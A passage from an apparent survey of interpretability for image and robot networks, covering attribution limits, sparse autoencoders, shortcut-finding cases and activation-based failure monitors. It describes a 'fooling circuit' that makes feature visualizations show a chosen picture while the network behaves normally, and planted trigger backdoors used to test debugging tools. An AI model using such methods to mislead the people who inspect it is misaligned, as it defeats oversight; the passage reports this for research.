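Even a heatmap that depends on the weights may not be enough to answer the engineer's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from certain heatmaps about how a network would respond to a changed image. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of terms that each depend on one input, each input's contribution is what it would be if its term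 were the whole network. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular tool built on the order-averaging method from economics, have both properties.

One of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples is whether a network uses a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease. Imagine that the network's score includes a term that depends only on the watermark's brightness, which is 0 in the baseline and 0.8 on this X-ray. The two properties then force the watermark's contribution to equal the term at 0.8 minus the term at 0. Four networks might have these terms:

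| Network | Term at 0 | Term at 0.7 | Term at 0.8 | Term at 0.9 | Contribution | Effect of a slightly brighter watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | None |
| B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | Raises the score |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Lowers the score |
| D | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | Raises the score |

An engineer who sees a contribution of 0.3 cannot tell whether a brighter watermark would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. A contribution of 0 doesn't show that the network doesn't use the watermark.

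The theorem applies to every rule for reading the contribution. Say the engineer's rule turns it into a verdict, "responds to small changes in the watermark" or "does not". Let the rule's sensitivity be the share of responsive networks that it is guaranteed to catch, and its specificity the share of unresponsive ones that it is guaranteed to clear. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin would correctly identify 50% of the responsive networks and 50% of the others, on average. A rule that is guaranteed to identify 90% of the responsive networks can be guaranteed to correctly rule out at most 10% of the others, which is no better than labeling 90% of all networks responsive at random.

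The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary smoothly around its present value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of interest, as a black baseline usually does. The second is that, for any behaviour near the image, the networks the engineer cannot rule out include some that behave that way there and follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size can do this. If the engineer knew that the network was a plain weighted sum, the second assumption would fail and the contributions would be informative.

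The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM and occlusion, because they are not complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient, which ignores the baseline, gives the correct answer to the question about responsiveness when the change is small enough. The theorem is about guarantees, so it would matter less if training rarely produced networks like C and D.

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on trained networks, ten for each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing at identifying inputs to which the network responds strongly and at predicting whether increasing an input would raise the score. Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and LIME did no better on images. The image experiments tested single pixels, but people usually read heatmaps by region. Although the theorem extends to groups of inputs, the methods might still work better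 for regions than for single pixels in practice.

An engineer may care more about how the output would change if the X-ray had no watermark than if the watermark were slightly brighter. In the table, the watermark's contribution equals the change from removing it, because the watermark has its own term. The two can differ when inputs interact. For the earlier network that outputs the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients give the second input a contribution of 0, although setting that input to 0 would cut the output from 1 to 0. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: define the question, then run the network many times with the input changed.

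### Can a feature visualization show the wrong thing?

A feature visualization is usually unlike any photograph. Geirhos and colleagues exploited this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) by adding what they call a fooling circuit to a trained network. The circuit leaves a chosen unit's response to photographs unchanged, and the network keeps its ImageNet accuracy. But it controls the unit's response to the kind of image that arises while a program synthesises a feature visualization, so the finished picture can show whatever the circuit's designer chose, such as the Mona Lisa.

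Building the circuit requires access to the network, so this is mainly a worry when people outside a company have to rely on pictures it supplies. But the researchers also found that ordinary networks process feature visualizations quite differently from photographs, which weakens the case for using the pictures to understand how a network normally works. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had conceded in 2017 that feature visualization would never be enough by itself.

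A picture could still be useful if it helped people predict what a unit does. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), with 323 online participants and more than 12,000 trials. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy they thought would activate a given unit more. Some first saw feature visualizations for the unit, some saw other kinds of pictures, such as photographs that activate it strongly, and a control group saw none.

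Participants who saw feature visualizations correctly predicted the effect of covering part of an image about two-thirds of the time, compared with about 60% for those who had no pictures to guide them. Photographs helped about as much. This goes against the main argument for synthesising images, which is that they let people see what causes an activation. If they did, participants who saw them should have made better predictions than those who saw only photographs.

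### Are the features of a sparse autoencoder real?

A unit is part of the network itself, but the features of a sparse autoencoder come from a second round of training, so they might reflect the autoencoder more than the network. Developers commonly judge an autoencoder by how accurately it rebuilds the embeddings, how few features it uses at once and whether the features' directions are nearly at right angles. None of these measures shows whether a person could understand the features.

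Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted an automated score from research on language models. Their program cuts each image into 16 squares, and a captioning model describes each square. For a given feature, a language model reads the captions and activations from five images and guesses what the feature stands for. It then uses that guess to predict the activations for the squares of ten other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations, so a perfect score is 1.

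The team checked the score by giving 16 people the same task for two features, one for branches and one for water. The people's scores correlated with the program's at 0.62 across 14 images. The 95% interval is 0.13 to 0.87, so the agreement could be anything from slight to strong.

The team then compared 27 combinations of autoencoder design, vision network and image collection. Every autoencoder rebuilt the embeddings well, accounting for 89–99% of their variance, but the average automated scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. The common measures mostly did not correlate with one another or with the automated score. The autoencoder with the best automated score got 0.001, one of the lowest results, on a measure of whether each feature responds to similar images. The autoencoder that did best on that measure, with 0.106, had an automated score of only 0.16. A developer could therefore make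 either one look better by choosing the measure. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a poor caption can also lower the automated score, so a low score doesn't prove that the features are meaningless.

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose raised a further doubt when they found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds learn different features, much as D'Amour and colleagues' networks relied on different shortcuts. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether these features still affect the network's output in the same way. Li trained five autoencoders in each of three settings, paired features from different autoencoders by how closely their directions agreed, and removed the two features in each pair from the vision network separately. A pair passed if the difference between the two resulting changes in output was no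 more than half the size of the change from removing the first feature.

In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. Li also paired learned features with those of autoencoders whose directions had stayed random, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners among the learned features. So the matches are far better than chance, but an engineer who has named a feature can't assume that a retrained autoencoder will contain one that does the same thing.

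Li's random directions also show that accurate rebuilding proves little. Autoencoders with those directions needed more active features, but still accounted for about 82–89% of the variance, compared with 90–96% for fully trained ones. In language models, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that rare features often switch off when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning.

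### Testing a picture by changing something

One remedy for many of these problems is to derive a prediction from the picture and test it with an intervention. If a heatmap or a feature suggests that an X-ray network detects chest tubes, erasing a tube from the image should lower the score for "collapsed lung". If the score doesn't change, the explanation is doubtful, however convincing the picture looks. Comparing pictures with one another, or with a doctor's outline, cannot refute an explanation so directly.

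But Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to covering things with grey squares applies here too, since the score may fall only because the altered image is unlike the training images. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their own intervention has this weakness. They chose blurred copies because blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, and they note that another kind of replacement would have given different measurements.

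The same uncertainty makes a poor result hard to interpret. Nishankar and colleagues correlated the importance that heatmaps gave to parts of an image with the effect of altering those parts. The correlations clustered near zero, and for gradient maps they ranged from −0.027 to 0.048 across the eight networks. The correlations alone don't show whether the heatmaps were largely unfaithful or the altered images were too strange for the test to detect faithfulness.

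Interventions inside a network have a similar weakness, since setting one feature to zero can produce a combination of activations that no photograph would. To reduce one source of error, Gu and colleagues add their change to the original embedding instead of replacing the whole embedding with the autoencoder's version, which would add errors everywhere. They also edit only the patches where the feature is most active.

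Retraining the network on images with grey squares would make the squares familiar, but the retrained network might use different cues from the original. Comparing real X-rays taken before and after doctors insert a tube avoids artificial images, but the treatment also changes the lung.

An engineer can learn more by combining imperfect interventions. They can replace the tube with realistic tissue, replace an equally large area elsewhere in the chest as a control, and add a tube to a healthy patient's X-ray. If removing the tube lowered the "collapsed lung" score, the strangeness of the edited image alone could explain the drop. Strangeness would be a much less likely explanation if adding a tube to a healthy chest raised the score.

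## Do the tools help engineers find and fix faults?

An engineer can test for a cue such as a chest tube only after suspecting it, so pictures of a network's workings would help most by suggesting what to test. In *iNNspector*, Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024) define debugging a neural network as finding and fixing errors in its architecture, behaviour or training data. They note that a network's errors, unlike those of ordinary software, often cannot be traced to a definite source. Developers also have so much data to examine that they often rely on summary measures such as accuracy, which shortcuts can inflate.

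A tool is useful for debugging if it leads engineers to a fault they would otherwise have missed or found later, and if they can then repair it. The published cases give better evidence that the tools help engineers find faults than that they help repair them.

### The horse and the copyright tag

Researchers often call a program a Clever Hans if it gets the right answers from an unintended cue. The name comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face.

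The best-known case in computer vision also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two programs that recognise 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs. One was a convolutional network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises hand-designed edge features. They did almost equally well on horses. Their average precision, which is high when a program ranks photographs with horses above those without, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier.

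Heatmaps made by relevance propagation highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the older classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the tags in almost a decade of using the collection.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a picture of a horse, and the older classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the network, probably because it had already learned about similar animals from ImageNet, which has categories for zebras and sorrel horses.

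So the program with the famous fault was not a neural network, although people often cite it as a warning about them. The case is still good evidence for heatmaps. The two programs' scores did not reveal the problem, but the heatmap showed a cue that nobody had suspected, and the edited photographs confirmed it.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

An engineer who looked at ten horse photographs might by chance see no tag, and few people would look through thousands of heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore wrote a program, SpRAy, that makes a heatmap for every image in a category and groups similar ones. A person then needs to examine only a few heatmaps from each group.

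The grouping uses a standard technique called spectral clustering. In its simplest form, the program fills a table W with the similarity between every two heatmaps and computes:

L = D − W

D is a table with the row totals of W on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. L has a set of characteristic numbers called eigenvalues, and the number of them that are zero equals the number of groups that have nothing in common. For example, two of four heatmaps might be bright in the lower left corner and the other two in the middle. If the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If all four heatmaps had a similarity of 1 to one another, the eigenvalues would be 0, 4, 4 and 4, so there would be one group. Real heatmaps always overlap a little, so the program looks for a large gap between the small eigenvalues and the rest.

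SpRAy found four groups among the older classifier's horse photographs. The heatmaps highlighted horses and riders in one group, hurdles and other show-jumping equipment in another, and the tag in the remaining two, one of upright photographs and one of wide photographs.

SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network. The network accepts only square images, so the software that prepared the photographs had filled the extra space by repeating the pixels at the border. In photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to treat as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this. When they filled the space differently, the network's output changed considerably.

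The aeroplane case is more relevant to current systems than the horse case because it involves a neural network and a fault introduced by a routine step in preparing the data. It also suggests that failing to spot a problem in individual heatmaps is weak evidence that there is none. But clustering can separate a shortcut only if the shortcut changes the pattern of the heatmap, so a cue spread evenly over the whole image might not form a group.

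### What COVID-19 detectors were looking at

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several papers reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks with similar training data to check what the networks had learned. All 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific articles and other online sources, while all 112,120 without it came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly in this data.

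The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked whether the networks' complexity explained this drop, but simpler networks had the same problem. The drop also persisted when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so the cause was not just that some infected patients' lungs looked normal.

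The researchers used heatmaps to look for the cues responsible. Some highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope, but the heatmaps also frequently highlighted the markers that distinguish the patient's left side from the right, and sometimes arrows, the edges of the image or the diaphragm.

DeGrave and colleagues also used a generative adversarial network to make X-rays without COVID-19 resemble those with it, and vice versa. This kind of tool trains one network to produce images and another to distinguish them from real ones, which makes the first network's images more convincing over time. The trained network changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but it also added or removed markers and altered the borders. The COVID-19 detectors reliably classified the altered images as the new category.

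The team also swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The networks then predicted a higher chance of COVID-19 for the patient whose X-ray now had the marker more typical of positive images, and a lower chance for the other patient. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect, so it is unlikely that the networks were merely reacting to the editing. Moving the collarbones to the top border of the image also raised the predicted chance of COVID-19, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

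The test in Valencia would have exposed the drop in performance without any heatmaps, but the heatmaps helped the researchers find its cause in the data. They also supported a more worrying conclusion, that the test was too easy. Differences in patients' positions appeared in both collections, and networks could recognise a patient's sex in both, so shortcuts based on such cues could still work at another hospital. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

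As in the aeroplane case, a few pictures would not have been enough. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system might appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that problems become clear only across many. DeGrave thought that clinical use of these detectors was rare or nonexistent. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

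Engineers can also check the data for shortcuts without explaining any network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each test for one cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate the positive X-rays in a collection from the negative ones, the collection contains that shortcut. COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, had shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither. This method would suit cues like sharpness that have no particular location and so show up badly on a heatmap, but someone must think of each cue in advance.

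### A melanoma network, from discovery to repair

The horse and COVID-19 studies were mainly about finding faults. Dreyer and colleagues also repaired a fault in a convolutional network that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions. They used SemanticLens, their tool for searching a network's units by words.

The researchers began with the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolving), which dermatologists use to recognise melanoma. They turned each letter into something the network might detect, such as a ragged border for B or a bluish-white veil for C. For "evolving", which a single photograph can't show, they chose a crusty surface. They also listed cues that should not affect the diagnosis, including hairs, plasters, rulers and reddened skin.

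SemanticLens matched each unit to the closest medical sign and the closest unwanted cue. Some units matched legitimate signs, such as the bluish-white veil, while others matched a ruler's scale, a blue plaster or red skin. The researchers then estimated how much each unit contributed to the network's answers. Red skin and blue plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma.

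For example, the photographs that most activate the unit for red skin show an engineer the cue and help them find the training images that contain it. The engineer can then disable the unit or change the training data. Dreyer and colleagues tried both approaches for all the unwanted cues. In one version of the network, they disabled 40 of the 512 units in the layer before the output. In another, they removed the training images with the cues and retrained the network on the rest, adding artificial versions of the cues at random so that the cues would no longer predict the diagnosis.

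Both repairs improved accuracy on test images without the cues, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. The gain was small, and this test could not show whether the network had stopped using the cues. To check this, the researchers pasted rulers and plasters from real photographs into the clean test images, or gave the images a reddish tint. Disabling the units barely helped, and the tint still reduced accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the cues.

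A likely reason is that the network also represented redness in units that the researchers had not disabled, much as Sharma's aircraft network could lose any single feature without changing its answers. It is also unclear why a red tint made images without melanoma harder to classify. Red skin was supposed to count towards "not melanoma", so the tint should have made them easier. Perhaps it changed how the lesion looked as well as the surrounding skin. A label and an importance score were not enough to predict what the network would do.

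The pictures were useful in the successful repair mainly for finding the cue and the affected training images. The rest was ordinary work on the data, and an engineer who already suspected rulers could have done most of it without SemanticLens. The search might still have saved time, since the alternative is to look through the training images by hand.

Such an audit can also turn up more suspected faults than anyone can investigate. Dreyer and colleagues checked 26 ImageNet categories and found that the network used background or other unsuitable concepts for all of them, such as snow for "shovel". Some of these concepts probably have little effect on the network's answers, so engineers would need further tests to decide which to fix.

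### Faults that nobody suspects

Dreyer and colleagues knew to search for rulers and plasters in skin photographs because earlier studies had reported them as problems. The case for visual tools would be stronger if the tools also exposed shortcuts that users do not suspect.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on images with added artefacts and confirmed that the networks relied on them. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation could reveal this reliance: heatmaps and similar methods, scores for the influence of named concepts, and rankings of the training images that most affected an answer. None was effective when the user did not know the artefact in advance. The results were especially poor for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background.

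This is consistent with the successful cases. A copyright tag is small, easy to see and well away from the horse, so when a heatmap highlights it, an engineer can quickly see that something is wrong. A blurred background fills most of the picture, and a heatmap that highlights it could equally mean that the network is using the blur or the scenery.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that heatmaps could suggest that a network relied on an artefact when it did not. Such false alarms waste time and could lead an engineer to try to fix a fault that isn't there. Swapping markers, as DeGrave and colleagues did, guards against this because it tests the network's response directly.

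Another way to test debugging tools is to plant a fault and see whether people can find it. Stephen Casper and colleagues did this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They trained an image classifier to give particular wrong answers whenever one of 12 triggers appeared, such as a small patch, a visual style or an ordinary object. Because they had chosen the triggers, they knew what each tool should find and could score it. Heatmap methods often failed to identify the triggers, even on images that contained them. They also tested tools that synthesise images, because these do not need a photograph that contains the trigger. Some of these tests used human participants.

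Planted faults allow fair comparisons, but they may differ from faults that arise naturally. A trigger that someone trained into a network may produce a stronger and more isolated response than the gradual influence of a hospital's scanner.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the pessimistic conclusion. It argues that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a score for directly comparing different kinds of explanation. The disagreement may be partly about whether a person or a program looks for the fault. The heatmaps of aeroplanes contained evidence of the blue strips, but the researchers missed it until a program had sorted the heatmaps. Explanations could therefore contain useful information about a fault without helping a person who examines them one by one.

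### Predicting that a robot will fail

A program could continuously monitor the activations inside a robot's neural network and raise an alarm before something goes wrong. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, tested this on OpenVLA, the vision-language-action model described earlier. They ran 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. The robot succeeded in 51.6% of the attempts. They set aside 95 attempts for testing.

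At each step, they averaged the activations from the previous 40 steps into a list m and estimated the probability of failure:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·m + b)))

The weights w and the constant b come from training on attempts with known outcomes. The researchers compared two versions of m, one made from the raw activations and one from the features of a sparse autoencoder.

They scored the predictions by AUROC, another name for the AUC used for the pneumonia detector. Here it is the fraction of pairs of one failing and one successful attempt in which the failing attempt has the higher predicted chance of failure. Suppose three failing attempts have predictions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two successful ones have 0.5 and 0.3. The failing attempt has the higher prediction in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

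A warning is useful only if it comes while the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues defined the point of no return as the moment after which the robot's estimated chance of success never again rose above 10%. They estimated this chance by going back to saved moments in the simulation and letting the robot continue several times from each.

Before this point, the AUROC was 0.71 for the sparse features (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79) and 0.65 for the raw activations (0.57 to 0.74). The intervals overlap widely, so the study does not establish that sparse features predict failure better. Over all the steps in the test attempts, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.80.

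An alarm also needs a threshold. These were the results for three of them:

| Alarm if the predicted chance of failure reaches | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures flagged in time | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

With the middle threshold, the alarm misses nearly half of the failures and interrupts a quarter of the successes. This might be acceptable for a robot that fails half the time, but it would work badly for a reliable one. If a robot failed in 10 of 1,000 attempts and these rates stayed the same, the alarm would catch about 5 or 6 failures and go off during about 248 successes, so about one alarm in 46 would be correct.

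The predictor may also rely on shortcuts. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts at one task but 12% at the moka pots, so a program could predict many failures just by recognising the task. The activations came from the network's earliest layer, before most of its processing, so a separate program that watched the camera images might do as well. Some researchers already use an outside vision-language model as a supervisor.

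Sparse features have the advantage that people can try to interpret them. In the 30 attempts that activated one feature most strongly, the robot failed 29 times, across four tasks. The videos showed it almost motionless near the object it was supposed to pick up. Rogers and colleagues had a vision-language model describe such patterns, then used the descriptions to predict the features' activity in new clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they shuffled the descriptions. Some descriptions predicted activity better than others, and one scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

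A description such as "gripper hovers close to the moka pot handle" shows what the failure looks like, which an engineer can also see in the video. It doesn't explain why the robot stopped. Rogers and colleagues treat these patterns as possible causes for others to investigate.

### The right goal but the wrong place

A robot can also fail when the object is in plain view and the instruction is clear. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a robot that puts a can of soup into a basket on command. When the researchers moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the robot missed it and the soup fell to the floor.

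Some vision-language-action models have one pathway for images and language and another that produces the movements. To find out what the movement pathway represents, Grant and colleagues recorded its activations while a simulated robot did one task. They then replaced the pathway's activations with the recorded ones while the robot had a different scene and instruction. With a model called π0.5, the arm followed the movements of the recorded task 99.6% of the time across 1,968 simulated episodes, heading for where the objects had been in the original scene.

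The effect was much weaker in two other models, at 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. On this measure, 50% would mean that neither task's movements prevailed. The division between the pathways was clearest in SmolVLA, where overwriting the movement pathway sent the arm to the wrong place and overwriting the vision-language pathway tended to make it stall. Grant and colleagues conclude that the vision-language pathway selects the goal and the movement pathway ties the action to fixed coordinates.

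Most of these results come from simulation, but the team repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm. Replaying the recorded activations made the arm do the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials for one pair of tasks and 18 of 26 with the tasks reversed. The arm never did so without the replay, and did so once in 48 trials with random changes of the same size. When the researchers moved the object 10–15 centimetres, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials with the replay.

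The 99.6% figure is less surprising than it sounds because the researchers overwrote the last two of the 18 layers in π0.5's movement pathway, which leaves the network little opportunity to correct the movement for the new scene. Without the replay, the real arm did go to the moved object. So the experiment shows that the late activations specify positions, but not that the robot normally ignores what it sees. A benchmark that Grant and colleagues cite is better evidence of rigidity. After small changes to the objects' positions, π0.5 succeeded at most 38% of the time, and OpenVLA did not succeed at all.

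If this account is right, a heatmap of the camera image can only help so much. It could correctly highlight the basket while the arm reached for the basket's old position. An engineer might then wrongly conclude that the robot had understood the scene and look for a mechanical fault. However, the experiments show that the vision-language pathway represented the goal, but not necessarily that it represented the basket's new position correctly.

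The study also shows that information can be read out of a network even when the network does not act on it. A simple classifier could tell from the activations which kind of instruction a model had received, with more than 99% accuracy. Yet when the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

Sparse autoencoders had a similar problem in one test with π0.5. The rebuilt activations preserved more than 95% of the variance in the originals, but using them in place of the originals cut the robot's success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%. The autoencoder had averaged over the 50 steps of a planned movement, which erased the difference between approaching an object and grasping it. Processing each step separately avoided most of the drop.

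### Changing a robot's behaviour from inside

If a feature controls some behaviour, engineers might be able to correct a robot by adjusting the feature instead of retraining the whole model. Häon and colleagues changed how far a simulated arm moved by adjusting "fast" and "slow" units. They also tried this method on a real UR5 arm, using a version of π0. They first trained the model on recordings in which the arm carried a toy penguin at different heights or a toy seal at different speeds. The instructions did not mention height or speed.

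Raising the units linked to "low" produced the lowest paths in ten attempts, and raising those linked to "slow" produced the smallest movements. Raising the units for "high" and "fast" had almost no effect. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have treated its normal behaviour as high and fast. Adding words such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than changing the units.

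The penguin result is stronger than the speed result because the arm actually carried the penguin lower. In the speed test, the researchers calculated what the model would do with its "slow" units raised, but the arm carried out only the unmodified movements. This made the comparison fair at each step, but it doesn't show that the slower robot would have finished the task. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group of units labelled "slow" can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and the difference would be serious in a machine working near people.

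More recent work aims directly at making robots succeed more often. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SteerAct*, choose one sparse feature for each task, using only 24 attempts whose outcomes they know. For each feature, they record how its activation rises and falls. Three successive activations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, for instance, follow the pattern "lowest, highest, middle", which is one of six possible orders. The frequencies of these patterns, with a few other statistics, summarise the feature's behaviour during an attempt. They then choose the feature with the highest value of:

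2 × d(success, failure) − d(success, success) − d(failure, failure)

Each d is the average distance between the summaries of two attempts whose outcomes are shown in brackets. If successes are on average 5 from failures, 2 from one another, and failures are 3 from one another, the value is 2 × 5 − 2 − 3 = 5. A high value means that the feature behaves consistently within each outcome but differently between the two.

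While the robot works, the program compares the feature's recent pattern with those from the earlier attempts. If the pattern is closer to the failures, and there is enough data to be reasonably sure, the program raises or lowers the feature by the amount that should bring it closest to the successes. Otherwise it makes no change. Across two simulated benchmarks and some tasks on real robots, this increased the success rate by about 10% relative to the unmodified models. An increase of that size would take a robot from 50% to 55%.

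This repair is modest but useful, and it doesn't require retraining the model. However, it makes little use of human understanding, because the program selects the feature by its statistics. An engineer could apply the correction without knowing what the feature represents or why the robot had been failing.

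## Do explanations help people know when to trust the machine?

An engineer who doubts a network's output can edit the image and run the network again, or retrain it. A doctor reading a scan or a safety driver in a test car can rarely do any of that, and must decide, sometimes within seconds, whether to rely on the machine. An explanation would help them if it looked different when the machine was wrong.

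### Trust and reliance

Explanations should help people calibrate their trust, which means relying on the machine when it is right and not when it is wrong. Developers often hope that explanations will make people trust AI more, but that is a worse goal because trusting a wrong answer does harm.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is how far the machine changes what a person does. They asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. The clinicians worked alone at first, then with a network's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. One measure of their reliance was:

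weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (network's estimate − initial estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the network estimates 220 and the sonographer then settles on 213, the sonographer has moved 13 of the 20 days towards the network's estimate, so the weight is 0.65. Whether this is good depends on the true age. If the true age is 215 days, the network was closer, so moving towards its estimate was appropriate reliance and ignoring it would have been under-reliance. If it is 203 days, the sonographer's first estimate was closer, and the same move was over-reliance.

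A person's overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. Suppose a doctor sorts 100 photographs of moles into melanoma and harmless, with help from software that is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, the doctor accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and rejects 8 of the 20 wrong ones, getting 70 + 8 = 78 photographs right. With explanations, the doctor accepts 76 of the right answers but rejects only 4 of the wrong ones, getting 76 + 4 = 80 right. Accuracy has risen by two percentage points, but the doctor now accepts 80% of the software's mistakes instead of 60%. A trial therefore needs to report separately how accurate people were when the software was wrong.

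People can rely heavily on wrong AI advice even when it comes with no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product did not exist, so the experiment measured only how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI.

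### A concept layer inside a planner

CW-Net, short for Concept-Wrapper Network, is one of the few explanation tools tested in a real self-driving car. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Motional, a robotaxi company, developed it. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published a later version in September 2026.

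CW-Net explains the car's planner, a neural network that scores possible trajectories so that the car can follow the best one. The planner received a symbolic description of the scene rather than pixels, so CW-Net can show how the planner responds to a cyclist in that description, but not how the car recognised the cyclist in the camera image.

CW-Net adds a concept layer just before the final scoring. The layer turns the planner's internal activity into a value for each of several named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner uses these values to score the trajectories. A screen shows the driver which concepts are active. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes with labelled concepts, and also trained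 it to imitate the original planner's decisions. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), Momchil Tomov, a Motional engineer who worked on the project, says CW-Net's driving performance differs from that of leading planners by less than 1%.

A toy planner with two concepts and two options, driving on and stopping, shows how this works. Stopping always scores 0, and the other score is:

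score for driving on = 1 − 2v − 2c

Here v is the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" and c is the value for "close to cyclist", both between 0 and 1. If v is 0.9 and c is 0, driving on scores −0.8 and the car stops. Someone who knows these values can also predict that the car would drive on if v fell below 0.5. A heatmap made after the decision can't reliably support such predictions, because the decision may not depend on what the heatmap highlights.

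The displayed concepts are faithful in this sense as long as their values don't carry hidden information about other things. They explain only the last step, though. A high v would show that the car stopped because the planner represented a stopped vehicle ahead, but not why the planner represented one.

### Three tests on a track

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net in a Motional car on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel. They used an early experimental planner, which Tomov says had notable gaps that CW-Net could help explain. The tests therefore demonstrated what the tool can reveal, but they were not a sample of ordinary driving.

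In one test, the car stopped for parked cars. This is the weakest of the three demonstrations because that version of CW-Net displayed concepts without using them to choose the trajectory. Like a heatmap, the display could have shown the wrong cause for the stop.

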